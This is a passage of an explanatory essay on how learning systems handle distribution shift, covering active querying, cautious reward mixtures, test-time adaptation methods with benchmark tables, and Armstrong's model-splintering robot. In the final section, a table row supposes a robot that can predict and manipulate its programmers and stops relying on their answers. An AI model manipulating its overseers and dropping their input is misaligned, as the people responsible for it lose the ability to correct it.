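An agent that has to act can ask for help in the same way. *DADAgger* (2023) describes an agent that learns by copying an expert. The agent runs its network several times, leaving out random parts each time, and asks the expert what to do in the situations where the outputs vary most.

This reduces the number of questions, but the agent will ask about the right things only if its candidate rules rely on different features. Lee and colleagues also tried asking for labels where the two ordinary networks disagreed, but accuracy on the worst group rose only from 34.8 to 36.0 per cent. Both networks presumably relied on the background, so choosing between them couldn't correct that shortcut.

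When nobody is available to answer, the agent can act cautiously. Armstrong suggests maximising a mixture of the rewards that fit its training, such as log R₁ + log R₂ for two rewards R₁ and R₂. Scores of 9 and 1 give log 9, while scores of 5 and 5 give log 25, so the mixture favours doing reasonably well on both. In CoinRun, this agent would collect the coin on its way to the end of the level.

Such compromises aren't always possible. A furry red cube can't go halfway into each bin, so a cautious robot would have to set it aside, and objects like this might pile up quickly. Armstrong also considers using log Q(e) to penalise any environment e that was improbable in training. But if time is one of the features, everything after training is improbable, and the agent can hardly do anything. Avoiding this would require information about which features may safely change, which the training data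 don't provide. Caution can limit the damage from a bad category without improving the category itself.

### Adapting without labels

In test-time adaptation, a trained network keeps adjusting itself during use, without labels for the new data. The fruit plant shows why this can't always work. Lemons used to have readings of about +1 for both shape and colour, and limes about −1 for both. Suppose the fruit now forms two groups, one near +1 for shape and −1 for colour, the other near −1 for shape and +1 for colour. The first group is lemons if colour has reversed, but limes if shape has. When the two kinds are equally common, both explanations predict the same readings, so the network can't tell which is right from any amount of unlabelled fruit, though one reliable label would almost settle it.

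The most common approach makes the network more confident. If the network gives category c a probability of p_c, its uncertainty is the entropy

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

A method called Tent adjusts the network to lower the entropy of its predictions, which is 0.67 for odds of 60 to 40 and 0.33 for odds of 90 to 10. This usually strengthens whichever answer is already ahead. It can help if new lamps make every fruit look yellower, because the boundary may move back into the gap between lemons and limes. If the colours of lemons and limes have swapped, the network becomes more confident in its mistakes.

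In *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), Nguyen Phuong, Nguyen The Minh and colleagues measured this on Waterbirds and on handwritten digits with misleading colours.

| Method | Digits, average | Digits, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.5% | 20.1% | 81.8% | 62.9% |
| Tent | 56.5% | 9.0% | 83.6% | 55.0% |
| EATA | 60.7% | 17.6% | 80.7% | 52.2% |
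| DeYO | 78.0% | 65.6% | 87.2% | 72.0% |
| DualTTA | 82.1% | 68.8% | 88.4% | 72.5% |

On Waterbirds, Tent raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy by almost eight points on the worst group, where the network's cue misled it. Average accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of how well the network adapted. EATA, which adapts only to pictures that the network is already confident about, did even worse on that group, since a network can be confident because of the background.

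DualTTA, the researchers' own method, also checks what each answer depends on. It cuts the picture into patches and shuffles them, which destroys the object's shape. Separately, it changes the picture's style, such as colour and contrast, inside the network. If shuffling changes the answer a lot and the new style changes it little, DualTTA treats the answer as probably right and makes the network more confident. If the reverse happens, it makes the network less confident. In one test with distorted photographs, 71 per cent of the answers it classed as probably right were correct, and 82 per cent of those it classed as probably wrong were incorrect. DeYO, an earlier method that also uses shuffling, already achieves most of the improvement in the table.

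These methods need no labels, but they use outside knowledge, because people decided that shape should matter more than style. This assumption could mislead a network that sorts aerial photographs, where texture is often the better cue. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) relies on a similar assumption. Its method removes features that change when a program alters a picture in ways that shouldn't affect the picture's category. According to the paper, this can also discard useful features, such as the colour of a strawberry.

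Adaptation can also make a network collapse, so that it gives nearly every picture the same few labels. *ZeroSiam* (2025) explains that favouring one category is an easy way for a network to lower its entropy. The risk depends on the network. In Nguyen Phuong and colleagues' tests on distorted photographs, Tent raised one network's average accuracy from 39.8 to 53.0 per cent but lowered another's from 31.4 to 20.9 per cent. On foggy pictures, Tent lowered the second network's accuracy from 34.0 to 1.3 per cent, and even DualTTA lowered it to 20.7 per cent.

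*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) finds that part of the problem arises before adaptation starts. A feature shift can merge the network's groups for different categories, and adaptation then reinforces the wrong grouping. *CAMA* (2026) finds a similar sequence in models that combine vision and language. It tries to prevent collapse by encouraging confident answers for each picture but varied answers across a batch, and this outperformed earlier methods in all but one combination of model and test. Varied answers can still be wrong, though. If the fruits in the fruit plant swapped colours, the network could fill both bins evenly with the wrong fruit.

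Some methods use a second copy of the network as a teacher, whose weights are a running average of the adapting network's. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that this only postpones collapse, because the teacher gradually absorbs the adapting network's errors. Keeping the teacher's weights fixed prevented collapse, and the adapting network could still outperform its teacher. The gosling's learned detector also stops changing, but no other network learns from it. Another remedy is to reset the network from time to time. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses as a warning sign that the network's answers are concentrated on a few categories.

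Even simple methods don't always lead to collapse. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no collapse in three methods, including Tent, over 256 batches of distorted pictures. Tent gave the largest average benefit of the three and helped most with the noisiest pictures. Distortions such as noise may leave the most useful features partly intact. Waterbirds instead tests a misleading cue, and there Tent worsened performance on the worst group. Together, these results suggest that adaptation without labels is much safer when the readings have degraded than when a cue has come to mean something else.

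### From blue to cancer

In *The blue-minimising robot and model splintering*, Armstrong imagines a version of Alexander's robot that learns from rewards and revises its own goal. It starts by shooting at a particular shade of blue and ends up treating cancer patients. Armstrong says that an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent wouldn't make this change by itself, so engineers would have to design it to.

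| What the robot does | Feedback it needs from outside |
|---|---|
| Shoots blue things and receives rewards | Rewards |
| Notices that most of the blue things are cells of a certain kind | None, if its sensors can distinguish them |
| Notices that some of these cells aren't blue, that some healthy cells are, and that shooting too much lowers its reward | Rewards |
| Infers that the reward may be a rough guide to destroying cancer cells | None beyond earlier rewards |
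| Acts cautiously, in a way that suits several possible goals | None |
| Asks its programmers which goal they meant, and repeats this as it learns more | Answers |
| Notices that the answers contain systematic biases | Many answers, and something to compare them with |
| Works out what less biased programmers would say, and uses the fact that a surgical team built it | The programmers' own account of what would count as less biased |
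| Makes difficult decisions about which patients to treat first | Earlier answers and examples |
| Can predict and manipulate the programmers, so it stops relying on their answers and stays cautious | None that it can use |

The early steps require more than Alexander's robot had. Average red, green and blue values can't distinguish a cancer cell from a healthy one with the same dye, so the robot needs better sensors before it can represent the right goal. The rewards also have to depend on something other than blue. Rewards from a meter that measured how much blue had disappeared would never discourage shooting loose dye, so the robot would have no reason to learn a goal involving cancer.

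Asking the programmers resembles the second stage of DivDis. The robot could show them a cancer cell without dye and a healthy cell with dye, and ask which one to shoot. One reader of Armstrong's work doubted that a much more advanced system could do this, because its concepts might be too abstract to put in a picture. Such a system could use its intelligence to work out how to ask, but only if it wanted to know what people meant, so asking would no longer be an independent check on its motives.

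The later steps are more doubtful. If the robot can predict an answer with certainty, hearing it adds no information. But the robot may be wrong about how well it can predict, and only real answers would reveal that. Once it relies on imagined programmers instead, their judgements come from its own model of people, so any mistake in that model affects both the goal and the check on the goal. The averaged teacher has a similar problem, because it absorbs the errors of the network it is supposed to guide.

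Armstrong thinks all the stages might be possible, because people manage them, at least imperfectly. The essay gives no algorithm and reports no experiment. A later comment on it, apparently by Armstrong, describes it as more of an idea for an approach than a finished theory. The methods tested so far cover the middle of this process, where a learner finds several goals or categories that fit its training and asks people to choose between them.
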